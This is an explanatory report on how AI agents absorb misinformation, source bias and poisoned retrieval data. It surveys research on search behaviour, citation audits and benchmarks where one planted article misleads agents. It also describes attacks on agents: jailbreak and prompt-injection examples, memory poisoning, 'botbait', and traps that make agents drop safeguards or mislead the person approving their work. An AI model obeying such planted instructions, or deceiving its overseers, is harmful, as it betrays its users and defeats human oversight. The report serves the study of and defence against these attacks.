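# How AI agents absorb and spread misinformation, bias and poisoned data

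## What AI agents read and how false information gets in

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools such as search, files and messages. People ask agents to compare suppliers, summarise the research on a drug, or sort an inbox and answer routine mail. For these tasks the agent has to read text, much of it written by people the user has never met, and some of that text is wrong. Misinformation is any false or misleading information, and disinformation is misinformation meant to deceive. An agent that takes in misinformation may repeat it to the user or act on it, for example by placing an order.

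Researchers have not agreed on what separates an agent from a chatbot. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) defines agents as goal-directed software that plans, acts and corrects itself across multi-step work, using tools and with some autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets four working criteria instead of choosing a definition: the system must run with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things in its environment rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. Of the 30 products, 12 were chat applications with tools, 13 were platforms for automating office work, and 5 operated a browser or a device. A plain search assistant would not qualify because it does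 not change its environment, but it reads web pages in much the same way, so most of the problems below apply to it too.

Staufer and colleagues also warn that verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation. This report uses "believe" in the same way, to mean that an agent treats a claim as true in what it writes or does.

### Five inputs

The first input is training data, the text the model learned from before anyone used it. A falsehood learned there is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the user has no page to check. The other four inputs arrive later through the context, the text the model reads when it produces an answer or action.

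Search results are the most familiar of the things agents read. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal set-up with two reading tools. One runs a search and returns a title, an address and a short snippet for each hit, and the other fetches the full text of a chosen page. The agent therefore decides which pages to open after reading only a few lines about each. An agent that writes long reports from web sources can repeat the retrieval step tens to hundreds of times in one session, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026).

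Agents read databases through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents from a store or search engine and places them in the model's context before it answers. A company's store might hold contracts, manuals and wiki pages that any employee can edit. Many agents also keep a memory of notes that carry over from one session to the next.

The last input is whatever tools and other agents send back. Of the 30 products in the index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, and 6 support a protocol for messages between agents. In some systems, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a research system in which the orchestrator plans the searches, reader agents extract information from the documents, and an aggregator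 agent condenses the extracts into a short report. The final text is therefore based on summaries of extracts, and the orchestrator may never see the original page.

### The path of a claim

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on malicious attacks against agents and divided an attack into six stages: insertion, exposure, interpretation, action, persistence, and finally detection and recovery. A similar sequence, with slightly finer stages, also fits claims that nobody planted.

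Suppose a bakery asks its agent which supplier to buy bread bags from. Supplier A's food-safety certificate lapsed last year. The false claim is that the certificate is still valid.

1. Somebody publishes the claim. A's own site may still show the old certificate, and a trade directory may have copied it from there. The author can be out of date, careless or lying.
2. A search engine or a database indexes the page. It may hold an old copy, or it may lack the certifier's register, which would settle the matter. A topic with so little reliable material that poor sources fill the results is a data void, and a small packaging firm could easily be one.
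3. The agent retrieves candidates. The wording of its query counts here. A search for "certified food packaging suppliers" tends to bring up pages that assert certification, and seldom pages that report its loss.
4. The agent selects pages to open. A mistake at this step is hard to see afterwards, because the page that would have corrected the answer is one the agent never read.
5. The agent believes the claim or rejects it. *Security of Deep Research Agents* treats this step separately from retrieval, on the ground that fetching the wrong content and believing the wrong content are different kinds of failure. An agent can fetch a false page and discard it. It can also fetch the certifier's register and trust A's website anyway. Truong-Le and colleagues note that an agent may process untrusted text as "an instruction, evidence, or authority". Taken as evidence, A's certificate still invites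 a check; taken as authority, it ends the search.
6. The agent reports or acts. The bakery gets a recommendation, or an order goes out. On the way the words "according to its own website" may drop off, and with them the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it.
7. The agent stores the claim, or somebody republishes it. If the bakery posts its supplier comparison online, the claim goes back to the first step with what looks like a second source behind it. That is not corroboration, which takes support from sources that did not copy from one another.

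A long time can pass between an agent reading false information and acting on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent retrieving a document during a routine search. The document silently corrupts the agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Anyone looking for the cause in that later session will find nothing unusual in the user's requests.

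### Four causes of the same mistake

The bakery's wrong order could have any of four histories.

False information could come from an honest error, such as an outdated page or a table the agent misread. No adversary is involved, so correcting the page may be enough to fix the problem.

An agent's mistake could come from source bias, a systematic tilt in which sources it finds, reads, trusts or cites. This can do harm even when everything the agent reads is true. For example, if the search tool favours big directories, an agent looking for a supplier may never find one that is cheaper and properly certified.

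An attack by content misleads an agent with false or slanted information that contains no instructions. In SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface*, Etay Maor, an executive at the security company Cato Networks, gives the example of an agent searching for a supplier. The agent keeps finding results that praise one firm as the gold standard and play up doubts about its competitors, so it becomes more likely to recommend that firm. A security tool that scans for malicious code may find nothing to flag.

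False information can also get in through poisoning, where someone adds or alters material that a model learns from or retrieves. For example, a person with access to the bakery's supplier database might change "lapsed" to "valid".

Attack by content and poisoning overlap. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper of March 2026 by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes two ways to poison a retrieval store. An attacker can upload a file to a shared company wiki, or publish false text on public pages and wait for a scraper to collect it. The second method is also an attack by content. Poisoning deserves its own name because the false text ends up in a store the agent already relies on, so it does not have to appear in open search results each time.

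False information also varies in intent. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, lists four kinds: material that is false by accident, such as a rumour; satire, which is false on purpose but not meant to fool anyone; disinformation; and "botbait", disinformation made specifically for AI agents. Botbait already exists in a crude form. When resellers were asking up to $9,000 for a new graphics card, people posted fake eBay listings that warned human readers not to buy, so that only automated buyers would be fooled. Schlichtkrull expects more botbait as agents become more common, partly because people may have fewer qualms about cheating a machine.

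Security research covers these causes unevenly. Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued 284 distinct attacks, but they left out ordinary model errors, hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis) and bias. They also required each attack to have an effect beyond an undesirable text response, so they would exclude one that only got an agent to tell the bakery something false.

### Instructions and data

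Most work on hostile web pages concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. Schlichtkrull argues that an attacker does not need instructions, and classifies attacks in two ways. An attack is direct if it comes in the user's prompt and indirect if the agent finds it in outside material, and it can work through either instructions or data.

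| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to play a character who can "Do Anything Now", then asks for a napalm recipe | Indirect prompt injection: a cooking recipe on a web page ends with an order to send 50 bitcoin to a wallet |
| Data | Persuasive adversarial prompt: a user tells the model that a grandmother used to recite the napalm recipe as a bedtime story | Attack by content: a page promises an agent free flights for life in return for a transfer of 50 bitcoin |

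In both indirect cases the attacker wants the same transfer, but the recipe page contains an order to make it, while the flight page contains a false reason to make it.

Schlichtkrull illustrates the difference with two notices from a seller of airline tickets, both offering a ticket for £100. One adds that the reader should ignore the seller's competitors even if they are cheaper. A filter that looks for hidden commands could catch this sentence because it is meant to override the user's task. The other notice contains no command, but adds that the seller will refund 90% of the price after three days. If that promise is true, the ticket costs £10, and an agent told to find the cheapest fare should buy it. The notice would read the same if the promise were fraudulent, so inspecting the wording can't show whether it is true.

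A filter could flag offers that sound too good, such as free flights for life, but an attacker can choose a more plausible lie, such as a 10% discount. Schlichtkrull adds that even human experts do no better than chance at detecting deceit from the form of a message alone. In Schlichtkrull's 2025 tests, all 19 models relayed more than half of the misleading documents they read.

An agent needs evidence from outside a document to judge which of the document's claims to accept. Developers can't solve the problem by making agents more skeptical of all claims, because an agent searches for information it lacks, and the search is useless if nothing it finds can change its answer.

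### The six classes of "AI Agent Traps"

Franklin and colleagues describe a broader category, the agent trap, which they define as content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent that visits a web page or other digital resource. They sort traps by the part of the agent each one attacks.

| Class | Target | What the attacker does | Commands or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides text in page code, metadata, images or formatting | Commands |
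| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Uses loaded or authoritative wording, disguises harmful requests, spreads stories about a model's character | Mostly information |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Plants false records in document stores, dormant entries in memory, or corrupted examples | Mostly information |
| Behavioural control | Action | Orders the agent to drop its safeguards, leak data or start a hostile sub-agent | Commands |
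| Systemic | Groups of agents | Sends signals that many agents react to at once, or invents fake participants | Both |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses a compromised agent to mislead or wear down the person who approves its work | Both |

Semantic manipulation and cognitive state traps matter most for misinformation. Franklin and colleagues describe semantic manipulation as working without overt commands, but one of its sub-types presents malicious instructions as education or safety testing to get them past a checking model. Another sub-type, which they call persona hyperstition, needs no attacker. People describe a model's personality online, the description reaches the model through search or later training, and the model's answers begin to fit it. Among the cognitive state traps, false statements in a retrieval store are plain misinformation, but an entry in an agent's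 memory may look harmless until a particular later request retrieves it.

The systemic class includes both false information and commands. A fabricated financial report that sets off a chain of automated selling is false information. So is a crowd of fake agents controlled by one attacker, in a way, because it misrepresents how many independent voices there are. An attacker can also split commands into harmless-looking fragments and place them in several sources, so that they work only once a team of agents reassembles them. For the human-in-the-loop class, the paper's early evidence is an incident in which hidden instructions on a page led AI summarising tools to present ransomware commands as steps for fixing a problem. In that case, the attacker used instructions to the tool to give its readers false information.

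Sources disagree about how real these threats are. The paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes more theoretical, and the scattered-fragment trap more hypothetical still. But according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin wrote on X that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. A proof of concept only shows that an attack can work in a test. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that there is a large academic literature on attacks against AI systems but relatively few documented incidents in operation, because attackers mostly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of their 30 products, mainly involving prompt injection in browser agents. Such records probably undercount attacks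 by content, because an agent that recommends the wrong supplier still appears to have done its job, unlike one that leaks a password.

### What "foundational attack" means

This term has no settled definition. Chu's survey has a "Foundation" layer, which covers attacks on the model itself, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). A July 2026 INSS memorandum uses the heading "Foundational Vulnerabilities (One-to-Many Risk)", which emphasizes how many systems a single weakness can reach. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) describes attacks on foundation models without using the term, but makes the related point that an attacker who compromises the underlying model at any stage of its life can affect every AI security-testing tool built on it.

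A foundational attack here means an attack on something many agents rely on, such as training data, a base model, a reference site or a tool registry. By this definition, a false edit to an encyclopaedia article that thousands of agents consult is a foundational attack, even if it never changes a model's weights. The definition excludes a jailbreak of a foundation model in one person's chat session. Base models are an obvious target, since nearly all of the 30 products in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

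## Which sources agents choose, and the biases this brings

An agent's choice of sources can be biased even without an attacker. Bias can enter when the agent words its query, when a search engine ranks the pages the agent can reach, when the agent picks a few of the results, and when it chooses which of those to cite.

### The query

The wording of a question greatly narrows which sources an agent will find before the search engine ranks any pages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a self-described liberal Democrat who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral race. She asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude linked to voter guides and advised a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. If those guides leaned left, it was because she had asked for that, so it would be odd to fault the agent. However, an audit that only tallies the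 political leanings of cited pages would count this as a fault. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews research on ordinary search engines and reports that users' queries vary in their political orientation, and that the results vary with them.

The choice of sources also depends on the subject of the question. Evertune, a company that tracks how AI models describe brands, found that about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on midterm-election prompts were "earned" domains, which are mainly news sites, compared with 41% across all Evertune's prompts in July. The gap may simply reflect the topic, since any search engine would return more news sites for a question about a Senate race than for one about running shoes. Evertune takes it as a sign that model makers tilted election answers toward trusted sources, which is also possible.

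The language of a question probably also affects which sources an agent chooses, since a search in Icelandic matches far fewer pages than one in English. There is little evidence on this. *Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) audited four AI search products but kept only English queries and excluded those about countries other than the US.

### What the search engine can reach

Many publishers block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite 2025 research which found that reputable news sites block them more often than sites carrying misinformation do. An AI search engine could therefore fairly rank the pages it can reach and still return worse ones than a person would find with a browser.

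Some sites block AI agents by accident. Before the 2026 US midterms, Ballotpedia, a long-established election reference with a staff of about 90, was blocking ChatGPT. Its chief executive blamed faulty security settings, and the site lifted the block in October (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*).

Licensing deals may also affect which sources agents choose. A reporter at Poynter (2024) looked at the first 100 links from a day of ChatGPT searches in November 2024, and only 32 came from outlets that had no deal with OpenAI. ChatGPT also declined to give excerpts from the South Florida Sun Sentinel, citing the paper's lawsuit against OpenAI. This was one person's test, and it is two years old.

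Search ranking adds further biases. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* cites studies which found that ordinary search engines concentrate on a small number of popular news outlets, and that Google tends to show more left-leaning outlets regardless of the user's politics. An agent that uses these search engines will inherit their biases unless a later step corrects them.

It is often hard to tell from the outside which of these mechanisms kept a source out. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an AI information service in Iceland. In 287 web-search answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. A block, a low ranking or the model's choice could each explain this.

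### Which results the agent picks

When agents choose among search results, their models favour some sources over others. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. Each model wrote its own query, received up to ten web results, and selected the items it would recommend.

Counting selections per site would prove little, because a site may simply have better items or a higher place in the list. So the team compared only items from different sites that met exactly the same requirements, according to a separate model that could not see where the items came from. They also showed each list in every rotation, which put each item in each position once, and compared two items only at the same position. From these comparisons they estimated a rating $\beta_s$ for each site $s$, much as a chess federation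 estimates players' strength from their games, and converted it into a preference score:

$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta_s/2}}$$

The average site has a rating of 0. The parameter $\nu$ controls how often a comparison ends in a tie, where the agent selects both items or neither. A score of 0.10 means the agent is expected to select the site's items 10 percentage points more often than an average site's.

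Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains, and these were mostly the same sites across models. For the four most frequent sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site showed a significant preference for or against the site. The median score was +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

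These preferences were strong enough to make agents choose worse items over better ones. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better item from a disfavoured one, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). They chose it 2% of the time when the better item came from the favoured site and the worse item from the disfavoured one, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

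The site's name and address account for at least part of the gap between favoured and disfavoured sites. Adding them back to lists that had hidden them widened the gap by almost 12 points on average, and in most models the address alone accounted for nearly all of that increase. The team also swapped the site labels on pairs of otherwise unchanged items. In all 12 models and all three domains, an item did better under the favoured label. The gain ranged from 2.5 points (Llama 4 Scout choosing hotels) to 64.7 (Llama 4 Maverick choosing products).

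A preference like this can be reasonable when a listing leaves out the price, because the retailer's name is a clue to what the item might cost. Song and colleagues saw agents justify picking a favoured retailer's item by saying that the retailer usually has low prices. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the favoured site's share in all five models the team tested, by between 2.8 and 28.3 percentage points. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured site about 94% of the time, so guessing at missing prices can't fully explain the preference.

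Training can create a new preference for a source. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products, always rewarding the product that better met the request. In one version, the better product carried a particular shop's label 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop in 70–75% of pairs where both products were equally good, because they had learned to use the label as a shortcut. When the better product carried the label half the time in training, they stayed near 50%.

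Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment on news in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust*. They used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Twelve mostly small models each chose one of three articles per event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names moved most models toward left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models still favored those outlets' names when they were attached to right-leaning articles. The names widened the gap but were not the only reason that models chose right-leaning articles less often. The smallest models chose fairly evenly between outlets, perhaps because they can absorb less about outlets' reputations from their training text.

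Some of the preferences Khan and colleagues found seem to reflect knowledge of the sources. When recommending seminar readings, the models chose a paper labelled as coming from the medical journal NEJM in 96% of comparisons if the topic was health and 19% if it was computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the outlet's name, but in only 53% when given its X handle. Models also gave different weight to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt stated its age or its founding year.

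Telling a model not to favour particular sources is not much use. In news selection, such an instruction barely changed the choices and sometimes strengthened the lean. Song and colleagues got a similar result with shops. Telling the model that a site's address had no relation to price moved selections by 1.3 points at most, but telling it that the disfavoured retailer is usually cheap cut the favoured site's share by 7 to 23 points. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Nano to choose between sellers on Amazon, an instruction to focus on price raised its selection of the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. It seems easier to give an agent a criterion to use than one to ignore. That helps a shopper who cares about price, but it is less helpful with news, where no equally simple criterion can replace the outlet's name.

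### What ends up in the citations

Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 distinct pages on 7,675 sites. The 25 most cited sites, with Wikipedia first, received 23.8% of all citations, and a third of those went to government sites. Few of the 25 were news outlets. Most of the 7,675 sites (59%) appeared only once.

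The audit mainly aimed to find out how many of the cited pages AI had written. The team ran the AI detector Pangram on the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract, and it classed about 16% as AI-generated.

| Product | Share of cited pages classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true shares are probably higher, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 test articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. Nearly all of the machine-written pages (97%) came from outside the 25 most cited sites, so an audit limited to those sites would miss them.

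*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives much higher figures for ChatGPT, 38.9% of its references in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Different questions may explain much of the gap, since the January figure ranged from 20.6% to 41.1% depending on the type of prompt. Neither work shows that AI search prefers machine-written pages, because that would require knowing how many of the pages it could have cited were machine-written. If half the available pages on a topic were machine-written, a share of 16% would mean a strong preference for human writing.

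Machine-written pages can be accurate, but Duncan and Schaul, reporting for The Washington Post, found many that were not. They asked chatbots from six companies to make a voter guide for an address in each of the 3,100 or so US counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a site that one man had built with teams of AI agents, in 22% of its answers, and Copilot cited it in 75%. The site had merged two candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. It also credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated that error. A companion article, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), traces many of the guides' mistakes to sites that appeared to have been made with AI.

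This pattern arose without any attack. The Ballot Brief's founder hoped that chatbots would read the site, but said he strives for accuracy, and he changed how the site worked after seeing the Post's findings. The founder of a similar site, Smarter.Vote, suspects that chatbots favor it because it cites its sources. The pattern also changed between rounds of testing, so citation audits can evidently go out of date within weeks. After the Post showed OpenAI its results, ChatGPT's rate of citing the Ballot Brief fell to 4% in the second round. Claude had relied on established non-profit guides in the first round, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

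Partisan sites come closer to deliberate deception. Huo's NPR investigation, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), examined a group of websites of unknown origin. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR collected. Ten of the sites each promoted a single Democrat. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district "care about affordability", ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

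The test was small and covered one chatbot, but a data void could partly explain the result. The question names no party, and the pages that match it best say that some candidate cares about affordability. In a race with little local reporting, the candidate's supporters may have written most of those pages. The data void can't be the full explanation, though, because Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, so a different ranking or filter was enough to keep them out.

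### Biased sources and biased summaries

A one-sided answer can come from one-sided sources or from a one-sided summary of balanced sources. Fox News reported that three major chatbots, asked for the latest major developments involving the Democratic candidate Graham Platner, largely ignored a controversy over his old Reddit posts. David Bozell, president of the Media Research Center, called such omissions "the next phase of media bias". The chatbots may have read about the posts and left them out of the summary, or their searches may have led only to pages that didn't mention them. The user would see the same answer in both cases, but a developer would have to know which step failed to fix it.

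An auditor can test for bias in the summary separately from bias in the selection of sources. To test the summary, the auditor gives the model a set of articles with known and balanced leanings, removes its search tool, and checks which facts it omits and whose arguments it puts first. To test selection, the auditor records every page the agent retrieves, opens and cites, and has people rate those pages without seeing the answer. Citations alone are not enough, because the agent may have read conflicting pages and cited none of them. Khan and colleagues' experiment tests selection without search, and swapping the outlet labels also shows whether the outlet's name or the article's text determines the choice.

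Headline figures often combine poor sourcing and slanted text. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers an audit in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half failed without one. The 90% figure doesn't separate those with poor sources from those with slanted text.

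### Choosing a baseline

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), GPT models with web search checked claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, and they tended to cite left-leaning sources with high credibility ratings. In Iceland, by contrast, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* found that 57% of the citations it could match to a news outlet went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. Whether either result counts as a bias depends on the baseline auditors choose.

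One baseline for judging an agent's sources is ordinary search. Most people would otherwise use it, so the comparison measures what changes when they switch to an AI product. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compares the sources behind Google's AI Overviews with the ordinary results for the same query in the same country. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed to challenge false narratives less often than the first page of search results did. But search has its own bias, which this comparison would miss in an agent that matched search exactly. The measurements are also incomplete, as *The Rise of AI Search* could find ratings for only about a fifth of the domains in its results.

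Another approach is to ask which sources a good expert would have chosen. This works best when a question has a right answer, such as which offices are on a ballot. It also offers an innocent explanation of the PolitiFact result. If the outlets with the best credibility ratings happen to lean left, an agent that selects for credibility will end up left of centre without any political preference. But somebody has to pick the experts, and a critic who thinks the raters also lean left will not be persuaded by their ratings. Expert audits are also hard for outsiders to check. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* calls Forum AI's audit the largest independent assessment of its kind, but discloses that its author is one of Forum AI's experts.

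The last option is an even political split. It suits questions about values, such as whether a tariff is worth its cost, because expertise can't settle them and a user deserves to hear the best arguments on each side. Anyone can check the count, and it addresses complaints like the Media Research Center's. It works badly for matters of fact, because balancing the ten sites promoting Democrats with ten that covertly promote Republicans would make the answers worse. It also assumes two political sides, which many countries don't have. The Icelandic study avoids this problem by comparing the politics of each outlet's audience with that of the whole population. This method works in any country with a good survey of who reads what, although an outlet's audience is only a rough guide to the slant of any one article.

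## What agents believe when sources conflict

The pages an agent opens often disagree, so it has to decide which claims to accept. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites research that found contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question was unambiguous. A page can also contradict what the model learned in training, and the agent may then abandon a correct answer.

### Learned knowledge against retrieved text

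*ClashEval* (2024) measured how often models drop a right answer when the supplied text contradicts it. GPT-4o adopted the text's wrong answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When only the text was right, both models adopted its answer in about 90% of cases, so Claude Opus resisted wrong text more often than GPT-4o without also rejecting more correct text.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the weighing with a formula. Let $q(y)$ be the probability a model gives to answer $y$ before it sees any outside evidence, and $p(y)$ the probability afterwards. Then

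$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{w} \, e^{\phi(y)}$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the push that the evidence gives to the answer it proposes (zero for every other answer), and $w$ is the weight the model keeps on its own earlier view. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, requires $w = 1$. In nine models with downloadable weights, working on arithmetic problems, $w$ lay between 0.20 and 0.65.

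For example, suppose a model starts out rating the right answer 100 times as likely as a wrong one, then reads a source that favours the wrong answer 10 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, it should still prefer the right answer by 10 to 1. With $w = 0.4$, the initial 100 to 1 shrinks to about 6 to 1, so the source leads the model to prefer the wrong answer.

In all nine models, the weight was lower when the answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user typed it (0.30 to 0.85). That is a bad sign for agents, which get most of their outside information through tools, although the tools in this experiment did calculations and didn't search the web. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they tended to make the same mistake unprompted. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. If this carries over to web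 pages, agents will believe a page that repeats a popular misconception more readily than one that contains a new falsehood.

Being able to spot an error did not protect the models much either. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed solutions to logic problems, and separately gave them the same solutions while they were solving the problems. When a model had judged a solution invalid, it still used that solution 93–100% of the time.

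Making models skeptical of all new claims would block true news along with lies, because they accept both at similar rates. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on claims that contradicted facts they knew, some of them lies and some legitimate updates. When three differently worded reports supported each claim, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rose from 6% to 31% for the lies and from 6% to 41% for the updates. Acceptance by phi4, a smaller Microsoft model, rose from 7% to 25% for the lies and from 5% to 28% for the updates.

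The user's question can also be a source of false information. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 answered 88% of well-formed multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly, but only 19% when the question contained a false detail. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 96% to 70%. Most of the difference between the two models would not have shown up in a test that used only well-formed questions.

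### What makes a source convincing

When two retrieved pages disagree, the model has to compare them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) looked for features that predicted which paragraph a model would favor. Readability and range of vocabulary predicted very little. For every model except GPT-4, the best predictor was how closely the paragraph matched the question. Relevance is a reasonable way to find pages but a poor way to choose between them, because anyone writing a false page can include the question's wording.

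Later models do take a claim's source into account. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, with each fact attributed to an invented source. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

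A source's past accuracy is usually better evidence than its type, but models vary widely in whether they use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two sources that disagreed. One had been right in 7 of its last 8 reports, the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim it would support. They then swapped the two records. A reader who cared about accuracy would switch sides every time, since nothing else separated the sources.

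| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but reliability had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices. Testing whether a model can recognise a good source is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will rely on one.

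### The Synthetic Web benchmark

In those experiments, researchers gave the models the evidence. An agent also decides what to search for, which pages to read and when to stop. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested all of this together on invented webs.

GPT-5 wrote four small webs, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 sites, about laws, organisations and studies that do not exist, so models could not answer from memory. GPT-5 also tried every question four times without searching, and Shah and Ozgur dropped any question it got right at least twice, which left 587. Each search returned ten results, and the agent could search and open any article in full for up to 100 rounds. In the adversarial condition, the only change was that one false article on the question's topic appeared at the top of the agent's first search results.

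One question is about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles on different sites give the correct figure, $2.5 million. A single false article gives $8.7 million, cites a review that doesn't exist, and calls the $2.5 million figure "widely misreported". GPT-4o ran one search, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

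Each model tried every question ten times in each condition, or 5,870 attempts.

| Model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents did little extra research when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question (searches and page reads together) without it and 6.61 with it. The models' accuracy fell sharply, but their stated confidence stayed high. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

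The human scores show little more than that the questions were answerable. They cover 50 questions from one of the four webs, and people answered each question in both conditions. The result for the models is more reliable, because the drop appeared in all four webs and was far larger than the variation between runs. But the models are now old, and the results for o4-mini and o1-mini don't show the effect of false articles because both models failed even without one. The prompt included instructions to be skeptical and to cross-reference, but no procedure for doing so. A commercial product with its own verification step might do better.

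Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents anchor on the first result, treating a high rank as a sign of reliability. They call this a hypothesis, and their experiment can't test it because they always put the false article first. The article also answered the question directly and discredited the true figure in advance, and either feature might have misled the agents even if the article had ranked fifth.

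### Newer models, and whether rank matters

*DRNOISE* (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and left the ranking to the search tool. Its 100 tasks closely resemble the bakery's problem. In one, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Certificate entries, shipment logs and other records lead to the right supplier by two separate routes, but no single record names it as the answer. In the second condition, the collection also contains a short trade review that names the wrong supplier.

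That one document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5, which had both scored above 80%, fell to 1%. The planted claim, rather than general confusion, caused nearly all of the drop. On tasks they had solved without the false document, these four models repeated its answer 73% to 98% of the time.

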